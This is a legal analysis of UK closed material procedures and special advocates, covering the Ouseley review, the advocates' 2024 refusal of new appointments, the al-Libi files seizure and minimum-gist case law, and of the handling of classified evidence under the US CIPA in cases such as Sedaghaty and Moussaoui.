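What special advocates achieve is hard to measure. If an advocate persuades a judge that an informer is unreliable, the judge's reasons may appear only in a closed judgment. If the government wins, an outsider cannot tell whether the advocate missed something or the evidence was strong.

Ouseley's *Independent report on the operation of closed material procedure* (2022) is the main official review, which Parliament required when it passed the 2013 Act. He took evidence from special advocates, government lawyers and the lawyers of excluded parties, and looked mainly at cases that began in the Act's first five years. According to the government's summary, he found that CMPs under the Act were meeting their objectives and that the practical fears raised in Parliament had generally not come true. He also made 20 recommendations.

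His terms of reference covered how the Act worked, not whether Parliament should have passed it, and he set aside objections that amounted to disagreement with closed procedures in principle. Objections to the ban on communication are largely of that kind. His report is therefore reasonable evidence that the Act did what Parliament intended, but weaker evidence that special advocates can make up for the client's absence.

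In 2022 a British official accidentally leaked the details of thousands of Afghans who had applied to move to the UK, and a court order kept the leak secret until July 2025. In a judgment from April 2024, published in August 2025, special advocates won for two people who did not know about the decisions being challenged.

The two had never heard of the decisions and could hardly have said what was wrong with them, so the ban on speaking to them probably did less harm than usual. This suggests that special advocates are more effective when a case depends on the government's own papers and reasoning, which they can read, than when it depends on what the excluded person did on a particular day. A single success cannot prove this, but it fits what the rules allow an advocate to do.

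### The refusal to take new cases

In October 2023 Angus McCullough KC, a special advocate for more than 20 years, announced in *The Special Advocate* (UK Human Rights Blog, 2023) that he would accept no new appointments until the government supported the system properly. On 15 April 2024, 25 of his colleagues, including 16 King's Counsel (the senior rank of barrister), told the Attorney General that they could not in good conscience accept new appointments either. According to his later article, *Secret Justice* (UK Human Rights Blog, 2024), the 25 were most of the special advocates practising in England, Wales and Northern Ireland.

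Much of the complaint was about delay. The law called for a review as soon as practicable after June 2018, but ministers did not commission it until February 2021. Ouseley finished within a year, but the government took almost another year to publish his report and had still not responded to it by April 2024. McCullough added that nobody in government had consulted the special advocates about carrying out the recommendations, that support in Northern Ireland was especially poor and that pay rates had not changed since 2001.

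The advocates had some leverage because the government cannot rely on closed material at a contested hearing without a special advocate. But a refusal also hurts excluded people, who lose the chance to choose an experienced advocate. McCullough acknowledged this and called his own decision difficult.

The government published its response on 29 May 2024, the day before Parliament dissolved for a general election. The table shows some of Ouseley's proposals alongside that response and what followed. It draws on the Civil Procedure Rule Committee's minutes from 2024 and October 2025, and on the version of Part 82 in use in June 2026.

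| Ouseley's proposal | Government response, May 2024 | Later position |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise closed written cases by special advocates | Accepted | In the rules |
| Let the government agree to messages without a court order | Accepted | In the rules |
| Let the court ask for a draft closed defence before it allows a CMP | Accepted | In the rules |
| Admit excluded parties to preliminary hearings except where secrecy requires otherwise | Accepted | Approved for April 2025 |
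| Issue a practice direction (detailed court guidance) on CMPs | Accepted | Form undecided in October 2025 |
| Let special advocates attend settlement talks | Refused | Not in the rules |
| Add a rule for bringing in a party named only in closed proceedings | Refused as unnecessary | Not in the rules |

A claimant has to decide whether to accept a settlement offer without knowing how strong the closed evidence is, and the government has refused to let the special advocate, the one person on their side who does know, take part in the talks. The government argued that settlement talks concern open matters and usually happen in places that are not secure enough for secret material. But Ouseley had suggested that special advocates speak privately to the government side, which would not require anyone to discuss secrets in front of the claimant. The government agreed to keep the idea under review.

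On practical support, the government promised more training and said it was looking for premises for a SASO office in Northern Ireland. It also promised searchable databases of closed judgments. Without these databases, lawyers on both sides have to rely on colleagues' memories to find out whether a judge has already decided a legal point in secret. The government gave no completion dates and did not mention pay. It quoted the special advocates' 2021 submission to Ouseley, in which they called SASO's service "generally reliable" and said it had improved since 2018.

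In *Washed-up*, McCullough (2024) described his reaction as "profound disappointment". He objected that the government had rejected recommendations and that many of its promises were vague, and said he would return only when it had carried out Ouseley's proposals.

Since then the new rules have made parts of the job quicker and clearer, but the ban remains. The extent to which the refusal disrupted cases is less clear. The closed judgments from the year to June 2025 show that special advocates were still working, though they may have taken on those cases before the refusal. In a 2026 judgment in *Witness IIA126, R (on the Application of) v The Chairman*, a challenge connected with the public inquiry on Afghanistan, the judge called the appointment of special advocates "unavoidably lengthy" but did not link the delay to the refusal. The Ministry of Justice reported in June 2026 that there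 were enough vetted court staff to meet demand, but the 25 had complained about support for special advocates, not court staffing.

### *Al-Libi* and the files in the safe

The worst known failure of support happened after most of these reforms. Mustafa al-Uzaybi, known as Abu Faraj al-Libi, has been a prisoner at Guantanamo Bay for nearly 20 years. He says US agents captured him in Pakistan in 2005 and held him in secret CIA prisons, where he was tortured. He is suing the British government, alleging that MI5 and the Secret Intelligence Service (SIS, or MI6) sent questions for his interrogators when they knew or should have known how those interrogators were treating him. The court allowed a CMP in June 2024, with both sides' consent. Al-Libi chose Tim Buley KC and Rachel Toney as his special advocates.

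Toney had already acted as a special advocate for Abu Zubaydah, who had made a similar claim. His case settled in July 2025, but files of closed material from it stayed in the safe at her chambers. Because they were taking up space, she asked SASO in July and again in November to collect some of them, but nobody did.

The files became useful when the government proposed how to search for documents in al-Libi's case, and his lawyers and special advocates thought the searches too narrow. At closed hearings in November and December 2025, Toney compared the government's proposals with what it had done in Abu Zubaydah's case. The government's barristers also referred to the earlier case, and none objected to her using its files. Chamberlain ruled in her favour on how widely the government had to search, and later scheduled a 23 February 2026 hearing on the timetable.

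SIS had asked Toney in August to return the Abu Zubaydah papers, before it knew that she was using them in another case. It became much more insistent in December. On 14 January 2026 Toney told SASO that she wanted to keep her remaining files until after the February hearing and that, if the government disagreed, she might ask the judge. An SIS lawyer replied to government colleagues that the agency's trust in her had been "dented" and that it was considering reporting her to her vetting officer or professional regulator. An MI5 lawyer raised the possibility of writing to the Attorney General.

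At 2.08 pm on 20 January, a GLD security officer emailed Toney that staff would collect the papers that day. She replied at 2.31 that she was out, that staff would need her help to find the right documents, and that she did not agree to the removal of anything she or other special advocates had written. She asked them to come later in the week, but the officer had already left and could not read his work email.

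Some time after 3 pm, three people arrived at Toney's chambers: a security officer, someone from SASO and a member of the GLD team defending the government against al-Libi. Staff at the chambers let them into the safe. The visitors identified the Abu Zubaydah files by the labels on the spines, took them, and deleted the case folder from her secure laptop. They also removed some papers she held as counsel to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints against the intelligence agencies, but put them back when they realised what they were.

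Three days later GLD let Toney look at the material on its premises, but only with security officers present. Security staff maintained that GLD owned whatever special advocates wrote from classified documents. Before she arrived, one of the staff had said that she could have been prosecuted under the Official Secrets Act if she had refused to give up the files.

The special advocates told the court that the episode looked like an attempt to gain an advantage by removing information that was helping al-Libi. On 6 February the government consented to an order returning everything to her safe in time for the next hearing. The head of GLD apologised to her for a "collective failure".

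In his judgment of 19 June 2026, Chamberlain declined to find that SIS had acted for an improper purpose. The agency's urgency came directly from Toney's use of the files in al-Libi's case, but its officers believed that the rules did not allow that use, and he accepted that they had general security reasons for objecting. The entry to her chambers was not unlawful either, because staff had let the team in and the team had not seen her email.

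He was still severely critical. The suggestion that Toney had behaved improperly had never had any basis, and the government's barrister dropped it only when the judge pressed him at a hearing in March. The claim that GLD could take back special advocates' notes at any time was bound to damage confidence in the advocates. SASO should have resisted the demand to collect the papers before the February hearing, and should never have let a member of the opposing legal team look through the safe. No one had thought enough about the confidential papers inside, which could include letters from an excluded person's own lawyers and material from unrelated cases. Nobody on the government's legal team had read the notes, but he thought the episode was still likely to make excluded people trust closed procedures less.

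He did agree with the government that a special advocate needs permission, from the court or from whoever supplied the documents, to use closed documents from one case in another. He would certainly have given Toney permission, and he said that advocates could still use what they knew from one case to expose missing disclosure in another, as long as they asked first. But comparing cases is one of the few ways an advocate can check the government's account without speaking to the excluded person, and the advocate must now show the government what they are comparing.

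GLD promised new guidance on how special advocates keep closed material and how officials collect it. It was to produce a draft within 21 days of the judgment, then give special advocates, courts and others, including the intelligence agencies, 28 days to comment. Chamberlain said that, at a minimum, only people working under SASO should collect material from a special advocate's safe, and that the opposing side must never see the advocate's confidential notes. He put off deciding whether the court should take further action until GLD had filed the finished protocol.

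## How much the accused must be told

A special advocate who has read the secret file cannot normally ask the accused about it, so the accused can only respond to what the government has said in the open. In some cases, British courts therefore require the government to give the accused a gist of the allegations that is detailed enough for them to instruct the advocate effectively. Effective instructions provide facts, documents or witnesses that the advocate can use to challenge the allegations. The government can still withhold its evidence and the identity of its sources. An American defendant is entitled to more, because a substitute for a classified document under CIPA must give the defence substantially the same ability to make its case as the original would.

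The rule comes from two 2009 cases about terrorism suspects whom ministers had detained or put under curfew without a criminal trial.

### Specific and general allegations

*A. and Others v. the United Kingdom* concerned eleven foreign nationals whom the British government had detained as suspected terrorists under emergency legislation of 2001. Two soon left the country, and the European Court of Human Rights examined what each of the other nine had learned about the case against him before SIAC.

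The government had told five of the detainees enough for them to respond. It had alleged, for instance, that they had bought particular telecommunications equipment, or had met named suspects at stated places on stated dates. Two others had learned little more than that they were accused of belonging to named extremist groups linked to al-Qaeda. SIAC itself had called the open evidence against these two insubstantial, and the Strasbourg judges found that they had not had a fair chance to respond.

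The last two men also won, although they knew a good deal about the case against them. The government accused them of raising money for terrorist groups. One had seen evidence that large sums passed through his bank account, and the other that he had raised money by fraud. Because the evidence connecting the money to terrorism was closed, they could explain where the money came from but could not challenge the connection that made it a security matter. An accused person therefore needs detail on the decisive point, however much he is told about the rest of the case.

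The European Court of Human Rights illustrated its test with an allegation that someone had attended a terrorist training camp at a stated location between stated dates. A person accused of this could offer an alibi or an innocent reason for being there without knowing who had reported it. The hearing is unfair if the open case consists only of general assertions and a court decides "solely or to a decisive degree" on closed material. The judges accepted that the government had compelling reasons for withholding the evidence, but still ruled against it in four of the nine cases.

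### Control orders and *AF (No 3)*

Parliament replaced this form of detention in 2005 with control orders, which let the Home Secretary impose curfews and other restrictions on anyone reasonably suspected of involvement in terrorism. Three men under such orders brought the appeals that the House of Lords decided in *Secretary of State for the Home Department v AF* (2009), known as *AF (No 3)*. AF, a British and Libyan national, had been told that he had links with extremists. He showed that his links with the people named were innocent, and both sides agreed that the open material did not justify suspecting him. AN faced general allegations about planning attacks. The open case against AE was that he had "a considerable jihadi pedigree" and had taken part in terrorist training before he came to Britain.

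Two years earlier, the law lords had disagreed about what such people must be told. Lord Bingham thought someone who could only deny a bare assertion had not had a fair hearing. Lord Hoffmann thought a special advocate was always a sufficient safeguard. The other three left the question to the trial judge, and seemed to accept that very little disclosure might sometimes be enough.

Nine law lords heard the new appeals shortly after the Strasbourg judgment and ruled unanimously for the three men. Lord Phillips said that an accused person must know enough about the allegations to give effective instructions, however strong the closed evidence is. Some of his colleagues agreed reluctantly. Lord Hoffmann said the Strasbourg court was wrong, but that rejecting its ruling would almost certainly put the country in breach of its treaty obligations.

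Lord Brown called the result something of a compromise. In a criminal trial, the European court does not allow a conviction to rest mainly on anonymous witnesses, because the defendant cannot attack the credibility of an unknown accuser. Someone under a control order is entitled only to the substance of the essential allegation, and has no right to learn who the witness is or even what the witness said.

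### Why the government cannot trade the gist away

The argument for the minimum gist is that nobody can answer an allegation without knowing what it is, and that a special advocate cannot supply facts that only the accused has. On this view, some disclosure is always necessary, however able the advocate and however good the reasons for secrecy.

The claim that people must know an allegation to answer it is clearly right when the dispute is about what they did, but weaker when the dispute is about the government's own reasoning. Special advocates won a case of the second kind for two Afghans who knew nothing about it. The special advocates in *AF (No 3)* accepted that they could usually test whether evidence was reliable and consistent, and suggest innocent explanations for it.

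James Eadie, the government's barrister, disputed the claim that advocates cannot make up for what the accused would have told them. He said that judges allowed for the accused's ignorance and that advocates compensated for it better than the Strasbourg court had realised. The judges who had read the closed files disagreed with each other. In AF's case, Mr Justice Stanley Burnton found that the advocates had done everything they reasonably could but had been ineffective without AF's instructions. Mr Justice Silber thought that AE's hearing had been fair, largely because of the special advocate's work. The advocates themselves told the House of Lords that they could not produce evidence contradicting the central closed allegations unless somebody gave it to them. Usually only the accused can prove, for example, that a meeting they attended had an innocent purpose.

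Even if both claims are right, secrecy might still sometimes outweigh the need for a gist. The government had argued in Strasbourg that an absolute right to disclosure would override other people's right to life and the state's need to protect its sources. Another objection was that some closed cases are so strong that no answer could make a difference. Stanley Burnton had been "quite sure" that AF could not successfully challenge one part of the case against him. If he was right, telling AF about that part might endanger a source without achieving anything.

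Lord Hoffmann found this persuasive. He accepted that apparently unanswerable cases sometimes collapse, but said this was rare and that no procedure can remove every risk of error. Lord Phillips partly agreed. The government had to show only reasonable grounds for suspicion, and he thought judges could have made an exception for overwhelming closed cases without a significant risk of injustice.

Lord Justice Sedley had given the main reply in the Court of Appeal. He thought it "seductively easy" to believe that a case has no answer after hearing only one side, and reminded judges that they had seen apparently conclusive evidence destroyed by ten minutes of well-informed cross-examination. Lord Phillips added that the low standard of proof counts against an exception, because reasonable suspicion can rest on facts that the accused could innocently explain, and a judge cannot reliably tell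 those cases from those where the evidence is overwhelming. He was also concerned about the resentment that unexplained restrictions cause among suspects, their families and friends, and about public confidence in the courts.

Sedley's reply seems stronger than Hoffmann allowed. Hoffmann was confident that evidence which looks irrefutable usually is irrefutable, but his confidence came from ordinary trials, where the other side could try to refute it. In a closed case, a false allegation that nobody can answer looks much like a true one, and the judge may never discover the mistake. This is a good reason for a fixed rule without an exception for strong cases. But it does not settle how much danger to sources or the public is worth accepting to avoid such mistakes. That is partly a question of values, and courts have answered it differently when less was at stake for the individual.

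### One allegation at four levels of detail

The informer's report that a man met a terrorist recruiter in Istanbul on 14 March illustrates the difference between a general assertion and a sufficient gist. Suppose the man was in hospital in Leeds that day, but often travels to Istanbul for work.

| What the government tells him | What he can answer | What the informer risks |
|---|---|---|
| "You support terrorism." | He can deny it and describe his opinions, but he has no particular event to disprove. | Almost nothing. |
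| "You have been in contact with people who recruit for a terrorist group." | He can go through the people he knows and explain those relationships. He may leave out the one that matters, and has no reason to mention the hospital. | Usually little, though more if he knows only one or two people who fit the description. |
| "You met a terrorist recruiter in Istanbul in March." | He can collect his travel, work and hospital records for the month, and explain any trip he did make. | A moderate amount. If the meeting took place, he can try to work out who knew about it. |
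| "You met this named recruiter in Istanbul on 14 March." | He can produce the hospital's discharge letter. If he was at the meeting after all, he can explain why. | A great deal if few people knew about the meeting, because he may identify the informer at once. |

The first version is clearly insufficient, and the second probably is too, since it resembles the general claims of membership that the European Court of Human Rights found insufficient. The third is close to the Court's training camp example, which gave a place and a range of dates. The fourth matches the allegations the Court found sufficient, but the training camp example suggests that the government does not always have to be so exact.

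The third version can work because the special advocate knows the rest. The man does not need to know that 14 March is the important date. If he sends the advocate his records for all of March, the advocate can compare them with the closed report and show the judge that the man was in hospital that day. The mention of Istanbul and March gives him a reason to look for those records, and the vaguer versions do not.

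An exact date and place would not help if the dispute were about something else. Suppose the man agrees that he met the recruiter, who is also his cousin, and the government secretly alleges that he handed over money. He still does not know that he has to answer an allegation about money, so he is in much the same position as the two alleged fundraisers in Strasbourg.

The informer's risk depends less on the number of details than on how many people could have known them, as it does when an advocate questions the accused. If the recruiter himself is the informer, the third version may already reveal too much. Lord Brown recognised in *AF (No 3)* that judges sometimes cannot separate an allegation from the evidence for it, or the evidence from its source. In those cases, he said, national security may have to give way to a fair hearing.

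The ordinary disclosure rules gave much more weight to protecting the source. According to the special advocates, whose account Lady Hale set out in *AF (No 3)*, judges in control order cases assumed that anything the accused learned would reach the whole world. They could treat disclosure as harmful even if it only strengthened a suspicion the accused already had, such as that someone was listening to his phone. As in SIAC, the fairness of the hearing played no part in these routine decisions. A judge taking that approach could easily keep both the month and the city secret. After *AF (No 3)*, the judge also has to ask whether what the accused is told gives him something to answer.

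### Disclosing more or losing the order

Under SIAC's rules, the Home Secretary can lose a point in the case by refusing to disclose an item, but only if SIAC thinks disclosure would be safe. A judge can require the minimum gist, however, even after accepting that disclosing it would damage national security.

The judge still cannot force the Home Secretary to disclose anything. The Home Secretary can either disclose more and try to keep the control order, or withhold the secret material and stop relying on it. If the order cannot be justified without that material, the judge must quash it. Lord Brown expected ministers to weigh the damage from disclosure against the damage from lifting the order.

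The High Court's *Secretary of State for the Home Department v AF* (2010) records that the Home Secretary revoked AF's order on 27 August 2009 and AE's on 22 September, having concluded that he was "not willing to make the disclosure required". By then AE had spent 1,221 days under restrictions, and AF just over three years, under a series of orders that began in June 2006. AF wore an electronic tag, had to stay at home for between 12 and 18 hours a day and, under one order, could move only within an area of about nine square miles. The one mosque he could attend used Urdu, which he did not speak.

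Because the government withdrew, no court had to decide whether the closed evidence was right, and the revocations do not show whether either man was dangerous. The Home Secretary may have given up a measure that protected the public in order to protect a source or a method, or the men may have lost more than three years to false allegations that they might have been able to answer.

Lord Hoffmann warned that the ruling might destroy the control order system. Two years later, Lord Brown noted that ministers had abandoned several orders because of it. But as Tomkins explains, Parliament replaced control orders in 2011 with broadly similar measures that also allow closed hearings. Ministers evidently still thought such a system worth having. Pressure to disclose can also show that some secrecy was unnecessary. Lady Hale observed in 2007 that authorities elsewhere, when pushed, found they could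 disclose more than they had first thought.

### Why Tariq had no right to a minimum gist

Kashif Tariq was an immigration officer. In August 2006 the police arrested his brother and cousin while investigating a plot to attack transatlantic flights. They released the brother without charge, but a jury later convicted the cousin of conspiracy to murder. Nothing suggested that Tariq had taken part. The Home Office nevertheless suspended him and withdrew his security clearance, saying that people close to him might press him to misuse his position. He claimed this was racial or religious discrimination, and an employment tribunal ordered that part of the case be closed.

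In *Home Office v Tariq*, the Court of Appeal held that Tariq was entitled to enough detail about the allegations to instruct his lawyers. The UK Supreme Court reversed this in 2011, holding that this minimum gist was not an absolute right in a claim like his, mainly because he did not face detention or anything close to it. He was seeking damages, and he had chosen a job that required security clearance.

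Their other main reason was that if the government had to disclose secrets to defend itself, it might have to pay people whose claims had no merit. Lord Hope thought this would give the unscrupulous "a field day". Lord Brown imagined a case in which an employee's relative had secretly told officials that the employee was hiding contacts with suspects. Officials could perhaps tell the employee that they were not satisfied with his assurances, but telling him which one was false might expose the relative.

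The UK Supreme Court also relied on *Kennedy v United Kingdom* (2010), a European Court of Human Rights case about a man who suspected that the intelligence agencies were intercepting his communications. A tribunal had told him only that it had not found in his favour, which could mean that nobody had intercepted anything or that any interception was lawful. The European court accepted this limited answer because even a summary could have revealed whether he was under surveillance.

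The Home Office had told Tariq that it was concerned about his relatives and the pressure they might put on him, which is roughly the second level of detail in the Istanbul example. He had lost the guarantee of a minimum level of disclosure, but he could still ask the tribunal for a fuller gist, which it could order if the case required it.

Lord Kerr dissented. According to the UK Supreme Court's *Press Summary of Home Office v Tariq* (2011), he thought that withholding information from a claimant while using it to defeat the claim breaches the right to a fair trial, and that only Parliament could remove that right, in unambiguous words. He regarded *Kennedy* as an anomaly.

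He also had a good example of needless secrecy. A minister, or someone acting for the minister, had a paragraph deleted from Tariq's copy of the tribunal's reasons for ordering closed hearings. The paragraph summarised an argument the Home Office had made in front of Tariq's own representative. Tariq received the full text about two months later, probably because the special advocate had intervened. Without a guaranteed minimum of disclosure, an excluded person depends more on someone noticing mistakes like this.

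The practical argument for the minimum gist applies to Tariq as much as to AF, since a special advocate cannot supply Tariq's explanation of his family relationships either. The justices treated the cases differently because of what each man stood to lose, and because they thought the government should be able to defend a claim for money. That distinction is reasonable, but the requirement is not limited to cases about personal liberty. A Lithuanian man won in Strasbourg in 2010 after losing his gun licence because of a secret police file, although the justices explained that case partly by the fact that Lithuanian law itself forbade the use of such evidence. British courts have also required gists for an Iranian bank, Bank Mellat.

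### Deportation appeals in SIAC

As *IR (Sri Lanka)* showed, most people facing deportation on national security grounds have no right to a minimum gist either. In *AF (No 3)*, Lord Brown gave two reasons for treating their appeals differently from control orders. The first was that deportation falls outside Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which guarantees a fair trial in criminal cases and disputes about civil rights and obligations. The second was that, in the deportation cases the law lords had just decided, the individual was making a case against the country that would receive him, by arguing that he would be in danger there, rather than answering a case made against him by the government.

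The second reason applies only to that part of an appeal. When the Home Secretary says that someone must leave because he met a terrorist recruiter, the government is making an allegation against him. The exception therefore rests mainly on the scope of Article 6. The Court of Appeal still applied the exception to the national security side of deportation appeals in *W (Algeria)* in 2010, the year before *IR (Sri Lanka)*. In 2009 it had already held that someone refused British citizenship could not rely on the Strasbourg ruling about detention.

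If the government tells a foreign national only that he supports terrorism and keeps everything else closed, a judge therefore cannot uphold a curfew on him. SIAC can still uphold his deportation, which may separate him permanently from his home and family, even though the allegation is just as hard to answer. The usual defence of this difference, which does explain it, is that states have wider powers over which foreigners may stay than over the liberty of people already in the country.

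It also means that a SIAC-style procedure does not guarantee a minimum gist. The detainees in *A. and Others* had appealed to SIAC, and the European judges said that a special advocate could not do the job "in any useful way" without enough information from the accused. In a deportation appeal, the advocate may still have to work without that information. The appellant then depends more on SIAC's own scrutiny of the evidence, and *Begum* has limited that scrutiny.

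## How a US prosecution handles classified evidence

An American prosecutor normally has to let the defendant see whatever the jury sees, so many disputes under the Classified Information Procedures Act (CIPA) concern secrets that might help the defence. The Congressional Research Service's *Protecting Classified Information and the Rights of Criminal Defendants* (2016) distinguishes leak cases from terrorism cases. In a leak case, the defendant may already know the secrets, and the government wants to stop the public from learning them at the trial. In a terrorism case, the government may want to keep secrets from the defendant as well as the public.

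### Protective orders and cleared counsel

Under the US *Classified Information Procedures Act* (1980), once a prosecutor has filed charges, either side can ask for a conference at which the judge sets a timetable for dealing with classified information. If the government asks for a protective order under section 3, the judge must make one covering any classified information the government gives the defence. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Synopsis Of Classified Information Procedures Act (CIPA)*, a guide for federal prosecutors, says the order should limit access to people with security clearances and set rules for handling the papers.

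The judge and jurors need no security clearance, but the judge's clerks do. Defence lawyers generally need one to take a full part in the case. The Justice Department tells prosecutors to warn any lawyer who resists getting a clearance that this will delay access to the classified material and may prevent it. If a lawyer cannot get a clearance, the court can appoint another who has one. The court also appoints a security officer from the Justice Department, who helps both sides with clearances and with storing the material.

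Judges sometimes forbid defense lawyers with security clearances to share classified material with their clients. A defendant charged over the bombings of US embassies in East Africa argued that such an order violated his constitutional right to counsel. A federal appeals court disagreed, because disclosure might have endangered lives and the order still let his lawyers discuss the relevant facts with him.

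Cleared counsel can do more than a British special advocate, because they can keep talking to the client after reading the secret file. But like a special advocate, they may find it hard to ask the client about the secret evidence that matters most. For example, if a lawyer reads that an informer saw the client in Istanbul on 14 March, asking where the client was that day may reveal what the judge has ordered the lawyer to keep secret.

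Security checks can also expose the defence's plans. Prosecutors charged Admiral John Poindexter with obstructing Congress over the Iran-Contra affair, in which US officials secretly sold arms to Iran and helped the Contra rebels in Nicaragua. They gave him hundreds of thousands of pages, often without clear markings showing which parts were classified. According to *Keeping Government Secrets*, a guide for judges (Reagan, 2013), Poindexter identified the documents he wanted to use, and a group of government security officers reviewed them without telling the prosecutors which ones he had chosen.

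### What the defence receives before trial

Prosecutors must give the defence certain material before trial, a process called discovery. This includes exculpatory material in their possession, which the Constitution requires them to disclose. Section 4 of CIPA lets the government ask the judge for permission to delete classified passages, summarise a document, or admit the facts a document would tend to prove. The government can give its reasons in a statement that only the judge reads, and the court keeps it under seal in case of an appeal.

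The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, set out the steps for the judge in *United States v. Sedaghaty* (2013). The judge first asks whether the ordinary rules would entitle the defendant to the information. If they would, the judge checks that the government has formally claimed the state secrets privilege, then asks whether the information is "relevant and helpful" to the defence. If it is not, the government can withhold it; otherwise, the judge decides what form the disclosure should take. Unlike someone suing the government, a criminal defendant who needs the information must receive it or an adequate substitution.

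The Justice Department advises prosecutors to first try to persuade the judge that as much classified material as possible falls outside their duty to disclose, and only then to ask to summarise the rest.

It is less clear how much of the intelligence agencies' files this duty covers. It extends to material held by agencies "closely aligned with the prosecution", but in 2016 the Congressional Research Service knew of no ruling on information held only by intelligence agencies. In the prosecution of Lewis Libby, Vice President Dick Cheney's chief of staff, the judge treated the CIA as closely aligned because it and the prosecutor had exchanged documents freely. If an agency was not involved in a case, a report in its files that would help the defendant may never reach the judge.

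### The defendant's notice and the closed hearing

Section 5 requires a defendant who expects to reveal classified information to notify the court and the prosecutor in writing, usually by a deadline the judge sets. The notice must briefly describe the information, including anything the defence expects a witness to reveal under questioning. Courts want enough detail for the government to judge what harm disclosure would do, although one appeals court has held that the defendant need not yet explain why the information is relevant. If the defendant gives no notice, the judge can bar the defence from using the information.

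The notice reveals part of the defence to the prosecution before trial. In return, if the judge allows the defence to use classified information, section 6(f) normally requires the government to disclose the evidence it will use in rebuttal.

The government can then ask for a hearing under section 6(a), which is closed to the public if the Attorney General certifies that an open one might reveal secrets. The defence normally takes part, unlike in many section 4 applications. The judge considers each item and gives written reasons for allowing or excluding it. Some courts apply only the ordinary rules of evidence, such as whether an item is relevant or repeats other evidence. Others weigh secrecy against the needs of the defence. In *United States v. Moussaoui* (2004), the Fourth Circuit, the appeals court that covers Virginia, narrowed the difference by treating this weighing as mainly a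 question of whether the information matters to the defence.

Joseph Fernandez, the CIA's former station chief in Costa Rica, had a plausible reason for wanting to use classified information in his defense. He faced four counts of obstruction and false statements over Iran-Contra, according to a summary published by Brooklyn College. He denied knowing that the White House aide Oliver North was involved in supplying the Contras, or that certain flights had carried weapons.

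According to a profile from Brown University, he wanted to use details of other secret projects in Costa Rica to support his claim that the Costa Rican government had built an airstrip because it feared a Nicaraguan invasion. He also wanted to identify three other CIA stations to help show that other officials knew about the supply effort, which presumably would have made it less likely that he had lied to hide it. Judge Claude Hilton ruled that both kinds of evidence were relevant.

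A lawyer may also ask a question at trial without realising that the answer is secret. Section 8 lets the government object, and the judge can hear privately what the witness would say before deciding whether to allow the answer.

### What counts as an adequate substitution

After the judge rules that the defence may use classified information, the government can offer a substitute under section 6(c). The judge must accept the substitute if it gives the defendant "substantially the same ability to make his defense" as the original information.

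The judge therefore compares what the defendant could do with the original and with the substitution, regardless of how much of the original text survives. A 1980 congressional report explained that the two need not be exactly equivalent, and that a defendant may lose insignificant tactical advantages.

Suppose prosecutors charge a man with meeting a terrorist recruiter in Istanbul on 14 March, but a secret recording of a phone call shows that he was in Leeds that day. A formal admission by the prosecution that he was in Leeds would help him as much as the recording, and perhaps more, because the prosecutor could not dispute it. Suppose instead that the secret evidence shows that the informer who will testify has invented three such meetings before. An admission that the informer "has sometimes been inaccurate" would help the man much less than the evidence itself, because his lawyer could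 not question the informer about the inventions and the jury could not see how closely they resembled this accusation.

Admissions worked reasonably well in *United States v. Salah* (2006), which Reagan describes. The defendant said that Israeli officers had tortured him into confessing. Instead of producing classified evidence, the US government admitted certain facts, such as that the officers were authorized to use hoods, handcuffs and shackles during interrogations. The defendant could question the officers about how they had treated him, but not about the classified matters behind the admissions. The judge told the jurors why they would hear admissions instead of the classified evidence, and let them decide how much weight to give the admissions.

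In Fernandez's case, prosecutors offered to refer to three secret CIA sites by number and to drop parts of one charge, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Security Issues Delay Ex-CIA Man's Trial*. Judge Hilton rejected the offer. The Fourth Circuit upheld his decision in 1990, saying the substitutions would have made the jury assess Fernandez's role and honesty "in a contextual vacuum", a phrase the Ninth Circuit later quoted. Using a number would hide a CIA station's location, which may suggest what its officers knew.

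Prosecutors sometimes want substitutions for their own classified evidence. Jeffrey Sterling, a former CIA officer convicted of leaking secrets to the author James Risen, argued that CIPA did not allow this. One purpose of CIPA was to prevent graymail, and his lawyers wrote that "the government cannot graymail itself". They thought prosecutors should either declassify their evidence or do without it. But the trial judge allowed limited substitutions if the evidence was relevant and not repetitive, and if the defence had not shown it to be unfairly prejudicial.

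### A slanted summary in *Sedaghaty*

Pirouz Sedaghaty, known as Pete Seda, was an arborist in Ashland, Oregon, who helped run the US branch of Al-Haramain, a Saudi charity. American officials suspected the charity of funding terrorism. In 2000 a donor in England sent the branch $150,000 for relief in Chechnya. Seda and a Saudi colleague withdrew the money, mostly as traveller's cheques, and the colleague took it to Saudi Arabia. On its tax return, the branch reported $130,000 of the donation as part of the price of a building in Missouri.

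Prosecutors charged Seda with falsifying the tax return to hide support for Chechen fighters. He blamed the accountant for the mistakes and said the money was for refugees. The government admitted before trial that it held classified information that would help him, but gave him only a two-sentence summary of it.

In the first sentence, the government said it had "obtained information" that a man who worked for Al-Haramain had passed the money to a representative of a figure linked to the fighters, to be smuggled into Chechnya. In the second, it added that the man "has claimed" the money was for needy families.

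Seda's lawyers asked for neutral wording or for the documents themselves. A prosecutor answered that "it's either all or nothing", and the judge left the summary as it was. The lawyers decided not to use it. A jury convicted Seda, and the judge sentenced him to 33 months in prison.

The Ninth Circuit ordered a new trial. It objected that the summary's wording presented the damaging half as fact and cast doubt on the helpful half. More importantly, the government had left out other helpful facts and some necessary context. The judges could describe these omissions only in a separate classified opinion. They found no bad faith but thought the government had looked at the material with "tunnel vision".

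Two other errors, besides the summary, contributed to the decision to order a new trial. Prosecutors had failed to disclose that the FBI had paid $14,500 to the husband of an important witness and had offered to pay her too. Agents had also searched Seda's computers more widely than their warrant allowed. The judges thought each error might have been enough to send the case back, but they relied on all three together.

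Judge Tallman, dissenting in part, argued that the summary was inadmissible hearsay anyway and that Seda had given up his objection by withdrawing it. The majority replied that the government had agreed to let the jury see the summary, and that Seda's lawyers could hardly have suggested better wording for documents they had never read.

Any summary that one side writes alone has this weakness. The prosecutors could see what was missing but had little reason to look for it, and Seda's lawyers, who had every reason to look, could not see the documents. The Ninth Circuit's use of the stricter test from section 6(c) matters because section 4 does not say how good a summary in discovery must be.

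### Summaries instead of witnesses in *Moussaoui*

Zacarias Moussaoui was in custody for an immigration violation when al-Qaeda attacked the United States on 11 September 2001. Prosecutors later charged him with six conspiracies and sought the death penalty on four of them. He asked for access to captured al-Qaeda members who might confirm that he had no part in the attacks and was meant for a later operation.

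Judge Leonie Brinkema ordered the government to let him question three of them by video link. The government refused, saying that complying would harm national security in wartime. Instead, it offered written statements drawn from intelligence reports of what the three had said in custody.

Brinkema rejected these. She considered the reports unreliable and found that the government had left out helpful statements by one witness and added at least one incriminating inference that his statements did not support. She ruled out the death penalty and barred prosecutors from suggesting that Moussaoui had taken part in the attacks or known about them, but she did not dismiss the case.

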